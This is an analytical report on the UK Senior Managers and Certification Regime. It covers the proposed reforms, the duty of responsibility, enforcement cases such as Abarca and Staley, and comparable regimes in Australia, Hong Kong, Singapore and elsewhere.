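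A minority of respondents opposed the changes, arguing that certification makes people below senior management feel accountable and that standards could slip without it, especially at small firms. Some feared that, under notification, a group's headquarters would press its UK subsidiary to appoint someone unsuitable, with no regulator to object beforehand. Lawyers in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* similarly warn about appointments that companies would vet themselves. The FCA accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, but says firms' continuing duties and the rules for senior managers would limit the risk.

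The Treasury received only 58 responses, mostly from financial firms and their representative bodies. Among the organisations it named, the Financial Services Consumer Panel appears to be the only one whose job is to speak for consumers. The savings estimate may also favour firms' interests. The law firm DAC Beachcroft noted that the FCA had surveyed firms about their compliance costs while preparing the proposals, and firms that want lighter rules have a reason to give high figures. The Treasury published no matching estimate of the misconduct that certification had prevented, which would be much harder to measure.

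Taxpayers had lost roughly £25 billion on RBS by December 2011. The expected cost of the reforms would exceed their £1.91 billion saving if they raised the chance of another loss that size over the next ten years by more than about 7.5 percentage points. That seems very unlikely, because the executives who could cause a bank to fail would still need approval. A more realistic danger is that an adviser mis-sells pensions at one firm and then moves to another that barely checks her record. Customers would suffer most of that harm, while the £229.9 million saving would go to firms.

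Moving the rules on statements of responsibilities out of the Act may matter more in the long run than ending certification. According to the Treasury, Parliament put so much detail in the law because confidence in the regulators was low after the crisis. Once the details are in their rulebooks, the regulators can adjust them quickly, but can also weaken them without a vote in Parliament. The FSA's record before 2013 is a good reason to worry about relying on a regulator's determination. But the duty of responsibility would remain in the Act, and regulators would find it hard to use without a clear record of who was responsible for what.

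The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, has called for faster implementation of the reforms (Recamara, 2026, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*). But the timing depends on Parliament. The Bill had not become law by 4 November 2026, when Salem and Borley (2026) discussed its potential in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*. The regulators' consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of that year and bring them into force in the second half, if the Bill passes in time.

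## The duty of responsibility and the test of reasonable steps

A statement of responsibilities shows a regulator which manager was in charge of an activity, but not whether that manager did anything wrong. The test for that is the duty of responsibility, which has applied at banks since 10 May 2016. It makes a senior manager liable for a breach by the firm if the manager did not take reasonable steps to avoid it.

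### The four conditions

The test is in section 66A(5) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, part of a section headed *Misconduct*. That section covers action by the FCA, and section 66B covers action by the PRA. A person is guilty of misconduct if all of the following are true:

1. The person was a senior manager at the firm.
2. At that time, the firm broke a regulatory requirement or continued to break one.
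3. The person was responsible at that time for managing any of the activities in which the breach occurred.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or stop it from continuing.

The duty of responsibility applies only to people a regulator has approved for a senior role. A stand-in without approval is not subject to the duty but must still follow the conduct rules. Senior managers who leave the firm remain accountable under the duty for breaches that happened while they held the role.

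A manager can be liable under the duty of responsibility only if the firm has broken a rule. If a bank follows every rule and still loses £1 billion on its loans, nobody has broken the duty. But some rules are very broad, such as the PRA's requirement that a firm act with due skill, care and diligence, so regulators can often find a breach after a serious failure. The manager can dispute that breach because, under the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), a finding against the firm does not bind a manager who took no part in that case. This protects executives whose former employer would rather accept a fine than defend them.

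Whether a manager was responsible for an activity is a question of fact. The FCA starts with the statement of responsibilities and the responsibilities map, but it also looks at minutes, emails, phone recordings and organisation charts to establish who ran the activity in practice. It refused to limit the duty to what the statement and map list, so a manager cannot avoid it by keeping the statement vague. Because the law refers to "any" of the activities involved, several managers can be responsible for the same breach.

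The FCA judges reasonable steps by asking what a competent senior manager would have done at that time, in that position, with those responsibilities and in all the circumstances. Mondaq's *Relief For Senior Managers?* describes this as an objective test, so a manager who did their best can still fail it. The manager's knowledge matters only as one of the circumstances, and the regulator does not have to prove intent.

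The reasonable steps test is a negligence standard, so a manager may still look reasonable if the rest of the industry was doing the same, as in RBS's purchase of ABN AMRO. The word "competent" may help regulators a little, because they could argue that a competent executive would have done more than others in the industry did.

### The plan to make managers prove their case

Parliament originally chose a tougher rule in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, a version of the reversed burden of proof that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had recommended. Under this "presumption of responsibility", a manager whose area had broken a rule would have had to prove that he or she had taken all reasonable steps. Financier Worldwide's *Senior Managers Regime* called the presumption a highly controversial part of the Act.

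The presumption was due to start with the rest of the regime on 7 March 2016. In October 2015 the Treasury announced that it would drop the presumption, and Kingsley Napley (2015) reported that it would also amend the order bringing the Act into force so that the presumption never took effect. The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 then replaced the presumption with the duty of responsibility (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 Commencement No 1*, 2016), so regulators now have to prove all four conditions.

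Supporters of the change argued that it was fair. Lord Garel-Jones told the House of Lords that it restored "natural fairness", according to Parallel Parliament. The government was also about to extend the regime to thousands of small firms, for which a reversed burden seemed disproportionate. MPs heard in February 2016 that keeping the reversed burden for banks alone would raise questions of fairness and competition, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate.

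Others worried that the rule would hurt recruitment. TradeArabia's *Britain scraps 'guilty until proven innocent' rule for bankers* noted that the rule had set Britain apart from its peers. A headhunter quoted in City A.M.'s *Treasury's U-turn plugs brain drain fears* said it would "undoubtedly" have put people off joining boards.

The argument about small firms is a good reason not to extend the presumption to them, but not a good one for abandoning it at large banks, where committees had most obscured who was responsible. Parliament already treated banks differently by making it a crime to cause one to fail. The warning about recruitment is hard to assess because the presumption never took effect, and headhunters have an interest in making senior jobs attractive.

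The Bank of England said the change made little difference, according to City A.M.'s *Treasury backs down on controversial guilty until proven innocent rule for bankers*. That is probably right when emails and minutes show clearly what a manager did, but the burden of proof matters when there is little evidence. Suppose a head of mortgages says she told her deputy to fix faulty affordability checks, but nobody took notes and the deputy does not remember the conversation. She would probably lose under the presumption, whereas under the duty a tribunal that could not decide whether to believe her would have to clear her.

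The change could also weaken deterrence. The hypothetical head of lending who could earn an extra £300,000 by growing too fast had an 80% chance of losing once a case began. If moving the burden of proof to the regulator cut that chance to 60%, her overall chance of a sanction would fall from 20% to 15%, and the expected cost of the sanction from £340,000 to £255,000. The bonus would then exceed the expected cost of the sanction, and would be worth taking if someone else paid her lawyers.

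The law firm Baker McKenzie argued that the duty was hardly new. The old principles for approved persons already required reasonable steps, and the tribunal in the Pottage case had held that what was reasonable depended on all the circumstances. The bigger change was in proving who was responsible. According to Parallel Parliament, Harriett Baldwin, a Treasury minister, told MPs that the old regime had made it very difficult to establish who was responsible, whereas the new one would set out responsibility when a manager was appointed.

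### What counts as reasonable steps

The FCA's guidance on the duty took effect in May 2017, almost a year after the duty itself. It lists 18 considerations, and the FCA says it expects the same steps as the PRA. The PRA's guidance is in *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), the latest version of a statement it has updated several times.

Managers of large firms have to delegate. The FCA's *Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* allows them to hand over a task, but they stay responsible for it. A manager needs good grounds to believe that the delegate has the skill and time to do the task. It would be unreasonable, for example, to give a complex problem to a compliance team that can only just handle its daily work. After delegating, the manager should ask for reports, question them and step in if progress is too slow. Accepting an implausible explanation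 without testing it is a breach.

Managers do not have to be experts in everything they oversee. If they lack expertise, they should get a proper explanation from someone who has it, and independent advice where appropriate. The FCA warns against weak monitoring of very profitable transactions and of the people who bring in the profits.

A manager who takes part in a collective decision must understand the relevant facts beforehand and contribute with reasonable care. The FCA holds managers accountable for their own contribution to the extent that the decision concerns activities they are responsible for. A manager who stayed silent on a committee can no longer assume that blame will fall only on the group.

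In *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2016), its consultation on the draft guidance, the FCA said it would not apply standards retrospectively or with hindsight. The conduct rules guidance takes a similar approach to delegation. A judgement that later proves wrong is not a breach if the manager considered the matter properly and reached a reasonable conclusion. A manager may also weigh the costs and benefits of an improvement that reviewers recommend.

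Records help establish who was responsible and let a manager show what he or she knew and did at the time. The FCA suggests writing down the scope of delegation in complex businesses and leaving full handover notes for a successor. One organisation objected that many managers leave on bad terms and cannot arrange an orderly handover. The FCA kept the guidance and replied that its expectations would depend on the circumstances.

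Firms also wanted the FCA to consider whether a manager had balanced competing priorities. The FCA declined, because it did not want busy managers to think they could give concerns about conduct a lower priority. It also did not set a minimum level of seriousness for a breach, though it considers seriousness when deciding whether to act.

### How the conduct rules differ

The FCA can show misconduct by an individual in three ways, and it can use more than one in the same case:

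| Basis | People covered | Must the firm have broken a requirement? | What the regulator must prove about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct rules | Approved persons, employees and directors | No | Broke a conduct rule that applied to them |
| Knowing involvement | Approved persons, employees and directors | Yes | Was knowingly concerned in the firm's breach |
| Duty of responsibility | Senior managers | Yes | Was responsible for the activity and did not take reasonable steps |

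Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires managers to take reasonable steps to make the business comply with regulation, overlaps most with the duty of responsibility. The main difference is that under Rule 2 the regulator does not have to prove a breach by the firm. A manager who ignores a serious weakness could therefore break Rule 2 even if nothing goes wrong.

The duty of responsibility would have been a much stronger tool than the conduct rules if it had reversed the burden of proof. Regulators now carry the burden under both, so the duty mostly gives them one more thing to prove. It does have the advantage that only Parliament can remove it.

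### The case against Carlos Abarca

In April 2023 the PRA imposed the first sanction under the senior managers' conduct rules, fining Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB. It relied on Rule 2, not the duty of responsibility. Abarca had been responsible for moving the bank, which had about 5.2 million customers, to a new computer system.

TSB still ran on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell made its takeover bid in 2015. TSB then decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform, which Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Abarca had headed SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in October 2015. His statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the migration, and he was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS.

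TSB planned to switch over in November 2017 but was not ready, and Abarca was instrumental in postponing it. The new schedule also slipped. TSB had moved a few services early, including cash machines and the mobile app, and all of them had problems. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, and in October 2017 a risk report warned the board that TSB could not see all the risks this created. Even so, according to the PRA's final notice, TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

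On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca about its readiness. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. It had asked its four most important suppliers for confirmations only the day before. Three had replied, and the fourth replied on 10 April. Most of the confirmations had caveats about outstanding work. The PRA described these assurances as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation" rather than statements of what the suppliers had done.

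Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April, the day the remaining tests finished, he signed a statement for the board. The bank's other department heads signed the same statement, but Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. He wrote that SABIS had confirmed it would meet its obligations, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received a 972-page memo recommending the launch, but its papers did not include the letter.

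TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April, with practically no way to go back. The customer data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it completely.

The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make TSB comply with the PRA's outsourcing rules. It set his fine at £116,600, or 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then cut it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. The reduced fine equalled between five and six weeks of his gross pay and came five years after the launch. The two regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

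### An unreasonable process or a bad outcome?

The failures came mostly from problems with configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA blamed Abarca for relying on SABIS's assurance when he already knew that some tests were unfinished and that the early services had gone badly, not for missing a particular fault. It concluded that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. This standard allows managers to make different choices, including some that turn out badly.

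If Abarca had reassessed SABIS after the early problems, obtained the final test results, questioned the suppliers' caveats and shown the board the letter, he would have had a strong defence even if a hidden fault had still brought the system down. The paragraph he actually wrote would have been just as inadequate if the launch had gone perfectly. A better letter might not have exposed the faults, but the PRA could criticise his process without proving that it would have.

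The outcome still mattered, because the PRA opened its investigation in response to the disruption and considered how many customers were affected and how long it lasted when setting the fine. A regulator will probably never investigate an equally careless manager whose firm avoids such disruption.

Abarca shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, but Linklaters noted that this played no part in the PRA's findings, so the findings offer little guidance on shared responsibilities. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable. The next case on reasonable steps clarified how the test works when one person does several jobs. Hunter, a former bank chief executive, had also done some of the work of the risk and finance chiefs, and the PRA assessed him separately in each role, according to JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined*.

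### Can managers know the standard in advance?

Critics complain that managers discover what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong. Baker McKenzie observed that the FCA, "looking at events subsequently", can often take a different view from the one the manager took at the time. Linklaters found the Abarca decision useful for managers who rely on assurances from others, but thought it did not apply generally and that more guidance was needed.

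The FCA replies that reasonable steps vary too much between firms to prescribe, and that it judges managers on the circumstances at the time. Its guidance also gives many examples of what not to do. A fixed list would be more predictable, but managers might simply complete it, as many do with the forms they sign under Sarbanes-Oxley.

In Abarca's case, the reply is convincing. Anyone who read the letter in April 2018 could see that it described tests that had not finished. The criticism is stronger on how much checking is enough. Abarca could have known that he should check SABIS's assurance, but not whether the PRA would expect him to examine four of SABIS's suppliers, the 11 most significant ones or all 85. Investigators who know which supplier failed may also find it hard to ignore that knowledge when they judge whether a manager should have checked that supplier.

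Financial firms' use of AI has made this uncertainty more pressing. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026, found no demand among respondents for a different accountability model, according to Simmons & Simmons. But it warned that managers may struggle to show meaningful human control when an AI system acts within set limits and people only monitor it, and it called for clearer guidance on reasonable steps. The FCA has since published findings on good practice in using AI, but the lawyer David Rundle thought they shed little light on what the regulator expects (Rundle, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). Abarca could have asked SABIS for its final test results, but a manager whose AI system makes thousands of lending decisions a day may not know which results would be enough to show reasonable steps.

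## What UK regulators have done with these powers

By JD Supra's count, UK regulators had successfully concluded only three cases against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules by early 2024, eight years after the SMCR began. One was the case against Abarca. The regulators have opened many more investigations, but most of those that have closed led to no action.

### Investigations and outcomes

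Most of the figures on senior managers come from the FCA's answers to freedom-of-information requests. In the regime's first year, the FCA opened investigations into two senior managers and 11 less senior staff, according to Compliance Monitor's *There are 13 enforcement investigations under the SMCR, reveals FCA*. The table combines three later answers: one from the FCA (2020), one covering 2022 to 2024, and one in Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025). The number of cases dropped by September 2020 comes from MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020).

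| Period | Senior manager cases opened | Closed | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to September 2020 | 34 | 12 | 11 with no action, 1 fine (another case was before a tribunal and 21 were still open) |
| 2022 | 12 | 6 | See total |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 | See total |
| January to October 2024 | 1 | 16 | See total |
| Total, January 2022 to October 2024 | 24 | 32 | 2 with a penalty or censure, 28 with no action |
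| November 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | Not given | Not given |

From 2022 to 2024, the FCA closed 32 cases but gave outcomes for only 30, leaving out two in which it had dropped the suspected SMCR breaches partway through. The answers do not cover the period from late 2020 to the end of 2021. The FCA had 21 open cases at the start of that gap and about 31 at the end, working back from the 23 it had open in late 2024. If it counted the same way each time, it must have opened at least ten new cases in between.

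The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025) gives figures for everyone the conduct rules cover, not just senior managers. By July 2025 the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of those rules, and 22 were still under way. The investigations had led to eight fines, six of them alongside a ban, or about one fine for every ten completed investigations. The FCA had also decided on some penalties that people could still challenge.

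In the year to March 2026, the FCA fined 18 individuals and issued 21 bans, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026). Those totals include insider dealers and others who may never have held a senior role. The UK has roughly 80,000 senior managers. Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA* estimated that the FCA had open investigations into about one in 5,000 senior manager roles.

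### The two cases against Jes Staley

The regulators' first case under the regime was against Jes Staley, who became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In June 2016, a board member received an anonymous letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer claimed to represent a shareholder and raised concerns about an employee, how Barclays had hired him, and how Staley had dealt with the matter at a previous firm.

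Staley thought the letter was malicious and told the bank's security team to find out who had written it. The next day, colleagues warned him that the compliance department might be treating the writer as a whistleblower, and the search stopped. On 8 July, compliance told him that the allegations about hiring appeared unsubstantiated and that it would soon finish its investigation. According to the FCA's final notice, Staley took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. Without checking, he told the security team to resume the search. A second letter, apparently from an employee, had raised similar concerns. Staley did not try to identify its writer, but finding the writer of the first letter could also have revealed who wrote the second.

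In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined Staley a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job. Each regulator set its fine at 10% of his annual income and then took off 30% because he settled early, so the two fines together came to about seven weeks' income.

The second case concerned a letter that Barclays sent to the FCA in October 2019, with Staley's approval, about his links to the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The letter claimed that the two men were not close and that their last contact was well before Staley joined Barclays. But Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. They had also been in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment, according to the FCA (2025).

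In May 2023 the FCA decided to fine Staley £1,812,000 and ban him from senior roles in finance. He challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal. In June 2025 the tribunal found that he had acted recklessly and without integrity, and it upheld the ban. The case was the first in which the FCA had tried to ban a current or former chief executive of one of the UK's "Big Four" banks, according to 4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA*.

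The Tribunal reduced the fine to £1,107,307 because Staley had lost some of his pay. The FCA normally sets an individual's fine as a percentage of their income during the misconduct, and it had included deferred shares that Staley expected to receive. After the FCA published its decision, Barclays refused to release them. The FCA argued that the shares should still count if, at the time of the misconduct, he could reasonably have expected to receive them. The Tribunal decided that it had to consider the facts as they stood when it ruled, as Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal moderates the FCA's enthusiasm for high fines* (2025) explains.

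The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that this approach can have a perverse result, since an employer that withholds a bonus for misconduct also reduces the fine. But the fine falls by only a fraction of the lost pay. If the rate were 20%, a manager who lost £1 million of shares would pay £200,000 less in fines and still be £800,000 worse off. The Tribunal can also increase a fine that seems too small to deter people.

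Neither case was about how Staley managed the bank's lending, trading or technology. The FCA also had unusually good evidence in the second case, because it could compare the letter with hundreds of emails.

### Dishonest managers and careless ones

Most of the senior people the FCA has punished recently had been dishonest or lacked integrity. In August 2026 it banned Paul Taylor, the former chief executive of Blue Horizon Asset Management, and fined him £489,000 over false claims in bids to buy a bank and Reading football club (Professional Adviser, *CEO banned and fined over fake claims*, 2026). In March it banned Kasim Garipoglu, the chief executive of an online trading firm, who had encouraged serious misconduct among his colleagues (Regulation Tomorrow, *New Notice in a Nutshell briefing*, 2026). The FCA has also fined Jean-Noel Alba, former deputy chief executive of H2O Asset Management,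 more than £1 million for misleading the regulator (Uhlig, *FCA fines and bans former deputy CEO of asset manager*).

The FCA (2026) published fines against 12 individuals between January and August 2026. Five of the notices cite the current conduct rules, and all five involve a failure to act with integrity.

The FCA also decided on a £99,600 fine for BancTrust's chief executive, Carlos Fuenmayor, because there were three matters he had not disclosed (Saunders, *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings*). It considered him negligent rather than dishonest. In January 2023 the FCA learned from a Spanish-language press article that a foreign authority had blocked his accounts. It asked BancTrust about the article, but the firm's reply, to which Fuenmayor contributed, did not mention the freeze (Stephenson Harwood, *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos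 Ricardo Fuenmayor*).

Cases about poor risk management are rarer. Apart from Abarca's, the clearest is the PRA's case against Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank. The PRA fined him £118,808 for failings that included not taking reasonable steps to control the business, and he agreed not to work in a regulated role again. Hunter had personally helped negotiate the transactions in question, so the PRA did not have to trace responsibility up through layers of management.

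Regulators have also used other rules against careless managers. In August 2026 the FCA fined Demetrios Hadjigeorgiou, who had run SVS Securities, £56,400 and banned him for a lack of due skill, care and diligence. His misconduct fell under the old Approved Persons Regime. The FCA (2026) reported that SVS had made £359,800 at its customers' expense and that some of them lost part of their pension savings. The FCA also fined Metro Bank's former chief executive and finance chief for their part in publishing misleading information, but under the rules for listed companies (Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds decisions against Metro Bank's former CEO and CFO* (2025)).

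Neither regulator appears to have sanctioned anyone under the duty of responsibility. All three cases in JD Supra's count relied on the conduct rules, and the FCA does not cite the duty as a reason for any of its fines up to August 2026. This isn't very surprising, since regulators have less to prove under the similar conduct rule.

### Why there are so few cases

The FCA says that the SMCR was designed to improve firms' culture and is not "primarily an enforcement tool". According to City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses 'suspiciously' low*, the FCA's chief has argued that the regime raised standards without needing "a huge amount of very aggressive enforcement", which implies that few managers face sanctions because few deserve them.

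Prevention could explain why the FCA opens few cases, but not why 28 of the 30 with a stated outcome came to nothing. Firms also keep breaking the rules. The FCA fined 16 in the year to March 2025 and seven the year after. Some of their managers had probably done everything reasonable, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them had. City AM noted that only 96 reports to the FCA, or 0.6% of the total, concerned bosses' poor behaviour. People in the industry found this "suspiciously few", and employees have an obvious reason not to report the people who run their firm.

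Delay is a better explanation, at least for firms that joined the regime late. HSF Kramer's *FCA enforcement an end of term report* (2025) gives an average length of 42 months for FCA investigations of all kinds closed in 2023/24. Ashurst found an average of 62 months for those closed between November 2024 and July 2025. Most firms joined the regime only in December 2019, so a five-year investigation into misconduct in 2020 would have ended in 2025. Between 2022 and July 2025, the FCA imposed 26 sanctions on individuals under the old rules for misconduct that the SMCR would cover today, so more cases under the current rules are likely. Delay is a weaker explanation for banks, which joined in March 2016, because ten years is long enough for even a slow case to finish.

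Cases about reasonable steps are also harder to prove than cases about lies. Emails can show that a letter was false, but deciding how much checking was enough requires judgement. Regulators have sometimes added to the difficulty by investigating poorly. In 2019 the FCA decided to fine and ban another senior manager, Stuart Forsyth, who took the case to the Tribunal. The judge said the investigation had "fallen well below" expected standards, according to Compliance Monitor's *Tribunal rebuffs Jes Staley's challenge against ban but grants fine reduction*.

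Supervisors can deal with some problems without a formal case. In 2025/26 the FCA opened 265 new intervention cases and secured 92 voluntary requirements, restrictions a firm agrees to accept. Linklaters says that the FCA reserves full investigations for the most serious suspected harm. These figures do not show how many senior managers lost their jobs after a supervisor raised concerns informally. Informal pressure may work on the person concerned, but it cannot deter other managers who never hear about it.

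The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, admitted to a House of Lords committee in 2024 that the FCA had investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door" and had not selected cases firmly enough, HSF Kramer (2024) reported. The chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that only a third of cases should end without action. Across all types of enforcement, that share fell from 52% in 2024/25 to 44% in 2025/26. The FCA now aims to run fewer investigations and finish them faster, according to WilmerHale's *FCA Enforcement Trends In 2025 And Expectations For 2026* (2026).

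Alder's account of a regulator that investigates almost everything does not fit the critics' simplest claim, that it is reluctant to open cases. But while the FCA was cutting its overall caseload, it opened only one new senior manager case in the first ten months of 2024. It then opened seven in nine months, three of them against chief executives. Ashurst suspects that these managers work at smaller firms rather than major financial institutions.

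The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2025) called the regime a "mere shadow" of the original proposal. It argued that the lack of fines and firms' strong support for the regime probably show that it lacks "teeth". Firms' support is weak evidence of this, since a well-run firm may like knowing who is responsible for what. But several respondents to the regulators' 2023 review worried that the threat of enforcement would weaken. The FCA replied that enforcement is necessary for deterrence and that more penalties would follow.

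The hypothetical head of lending, with a £300,000 bonus at stake, had an 80% chance of losing once a case began. If her chance were instead 2 in 30, as in the FCA's figures for 2022 to 2024, the expected cost of the sanction would fall from £340,000 to about £28,000, and her expected legal fees of £100,000 would deter her more than the sanction. The 28 people who faced no action may include many who did nothing wrong, so a manager who had broken the rules would face worse odds. But even if she paid her own lawyers, the bonus would be worth taking unless her chance of losing was above about 47%.

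## Senior manager regimes in other countries

Several countries have adopted versions of the UK regime, and comparing them can help explain why UK regulators have brought so few cases. If the regime's design is the cause, countries with different designs should have different enforcement records. The comparison is rough because these countries also differ in their courts, the size of their financial industries and how much their regulators publish.

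Australia was the first country after the UK to pass a separate law on the accountability of senior financial managers. Its Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) applied to large banks from July 2018 and to smaller ones a year later. A royal commission on financial misconduct then recommended extending it, so the Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) replaced it for banks in March 2024 and began covering insurers and pension funds in March 2025. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) runs the FAR jointly with the conduct regulator, ASIC.

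The table compares the main design choices. The United States has no regime of this kind, but its regulators have strong powers over individual bankers.

| Country | People covered | Who defines the responsibilities | Legal force | Does the regulator approve appointments? | Sanctions on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (2016) | Senior executives and some non-executive directors, with lighter rules for other staff | Regulators list roles and responsibilities | Law | Yes | Fines and bans |
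| Australia (2018, replaced 2024) | Senior executives and all directors | Law and ministerial rules list them | Law | No, the firm registers people | Bans, and court penalties for helping a firm break the rules |
| Hong Kong (2017) | Managers in charge of core functions | Regulators list functions | Regulators' circulars, backed by licensing law | For some roles | Fines, suspensions and bans |
| Singapore (2021) | Senior managers and other risk-takers, but no non-executive directors | Firms, using a list of examples | Guidelines | For some roles, such as chief executive | None under the guidelines, but bans and penalties under other laws |
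| Ireland (2024) | Senior executives and directors | Regulator lists roles and responsibilities | Law | Yes | Fines and bans, which a court must confirm |
| South Korea (2024) | Executives | Law lists duties and the firm assigns them | Law | No | Warnings, suspensions and removal |
| United States | Directors, all staff, controlling shareholders and some contractors | No list or map | Law | Mostly at troubled banks | Fines, removal and bans |

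### Executives, directors and everyone else

Australia's regime covers all non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not manage the firm from day to day. The UK treats them as senior managers only if they chair the board or one of its main committees, or are the senior independent director. Singapore's regime leaves them out because it is meant for the people who run the business.

This choice has already affected one case. Xinja, a small Australian bank, raised money from three investors in 2020 and reported it to APRA as the highest-quality capital, the kind that absorbs losses and never has to be repaid. Undisclosed side agreements with the investors disqualified it. APRA (2025) banned the former chief executive, Eric Wilson, for eight years and a non-executive director, Craig Swanger, for ten. It found that Swanger had altered documents he knew would go to its investigators.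 The former chair, Lindley Edwards, received a six-year ban in May 2026. APRA (2026) made no finding of dishonesty against Edwards but said the chair had "inappropriately relied on others".

Singapore's guidelines would not have covered Swanger. In the UK, he would have been a senior manager only if he held one of the listed board roles, but the basic conduct rules would have applied to him either way.

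The three Xinja bans were the only ones under the FAR on APRA's register in May 2026. The regime covers about 4,500 people (Martin 2026, *APRA and ASIC scrap two FAR reporting requirements*). One ban for every 1,500 people is a high rate by UK standards, but all three came from a single investigation into a bank that had already given up its licence. They were also for breaches of the BEAR, so they are little guide to how regulators will use the FAR's new duties.

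### Listed duties and maps

Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime closely follows the UK's regime. It lists responsibilities that a firm must assign to named people, and each person must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area. Singapore gives examples of core functions and expects each firm to work out what else matters in its business. A firm with an unusual structure may find Singapore's approach easier, but it could overlook a responsibility that a fixed list would have included.

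In Australia, every firm must ensure that its accountable people together cover all of its operations. Only larger firms have to send the regulators statements and a map. For banks, the threshold is A$20 billion of assets, according to APRA and ASIC's *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026). The regulators set no target for the number of people a firm registers. They warn that naming many junior people could dilute accountability, and that naming very few could make some executives responsible for areas they do not really control.

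South Korea introduced its responsibilities map after its regulators lost an important case. They had sanctioned Sohn Tae-seung, the head of Woori Bank, over risky investment products the bank had sold to customers. In December 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for Sohn because the law required banks to have internal controls but did not allow regulators to punish a bank's chief when staff failed to follow them. Under a law in force since July 2024, each executive must check that the controls in their area work, and the chief executive is responsible for the whole system. Regulators can reduce or waive a sanction if the executive took considerable care. Banks had to file their maps by January 2025, and other firms are following in stages.

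This is the clearest example of a map meant to fix a specific legal problem, but the law is too new for anyone to know whether the map has worked. A case about conduct in 2025 could easily take until 2030 to get through the courts.

The European Union is also moving towards individual accountability for senior bank managers. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has considered individual responsibility mainly when deciding whether someone is fit for a senior post. An EU directive that has applied since January 2026 requires banks to write a statement of duties for each senior manager and a map of how those duties fit together.

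Supervisors use maps for more than building cases. *When the music stops*, a comparison of six authorities published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that the PRA increasingly asks a bank to name the executive who will fix a problem, where it might once have addressed the whole board. APRA has also sent warning letters to firms that were late in reporting changes to their maps or statements, a failing that is much easier to prove than poor management.

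### Do the rules have to be binding?

Singapore's regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), chose guidelines over legislation. HSF Kramer explain that ignoring the guidelines is not an offence and carries no penalty, though MAS may treat a firm that does so as riskier. MAS can still punish managers under older laws. In 2023 it banned the chief executive and the chairman of Three Arrows Capital, a failed cryptocurrency hedge fund, from the industry for nine years. It found that they had failed in their duty as senior managers to make the firm comply with securities law.

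Hong Kong's regime also depends on existing law. Since 2017 the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) has expected each securities firm to name a manager in charge of every core function, such as risk management or a main business line. The banking regulator applied similar standards to banks' securities business. The managers-in-charge rules added no new offence, but the SFC could already fine, suspend or ban people under its licensing powers.

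In September 2025 the SFC used those powers against two senior people for poor supervision. It suspended a former officer of an asset manager for 12 months and banned an investment bank's former head of Asian equities, who had been a manager in charge, for five years. According to Linklaters' *Navigating senior management accountability in large financial institutions* (2025), neither knew about the underlying misconduct or took part in it.

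UK regulators have found such cases the hardest to bring. Abarca's case was similar, but he had at least signed a statement about the supplier that let TSB down. The Hong Kong cases suggest that a regulator can discipline a distant supervisor without a statutory duty of responsibility. They do not show that naming managers in charge made this possible, because both people also held licensed posts with separate supervisory duties.

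Binding rules help with the substance of a case. In Australia, an accountable person must take reasonable steps to prevent anything that would harm the firm's "prudential standing", roughly its soundness in the eyes of the regulator. APRA found that all three Xinja directors had failed to do so. The Australian duty could also cover a manager who takes dangerous but lawful risks, whereas the UK's duty of responsibility applies only if the firm has broken a rule. APRA has not yet tested the duty in such a case, since Xinja had misreported its capital.

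### Approving people or registering them

In Australia, a firm assesses its own candidate for a senior post, and someone acting for the board declares the candidate suitable. If the application is complete, the candidate is registered automatically after 21 days. The regulators can ask for more information but cannot refuse a candidate because they doubt the person's judgement.

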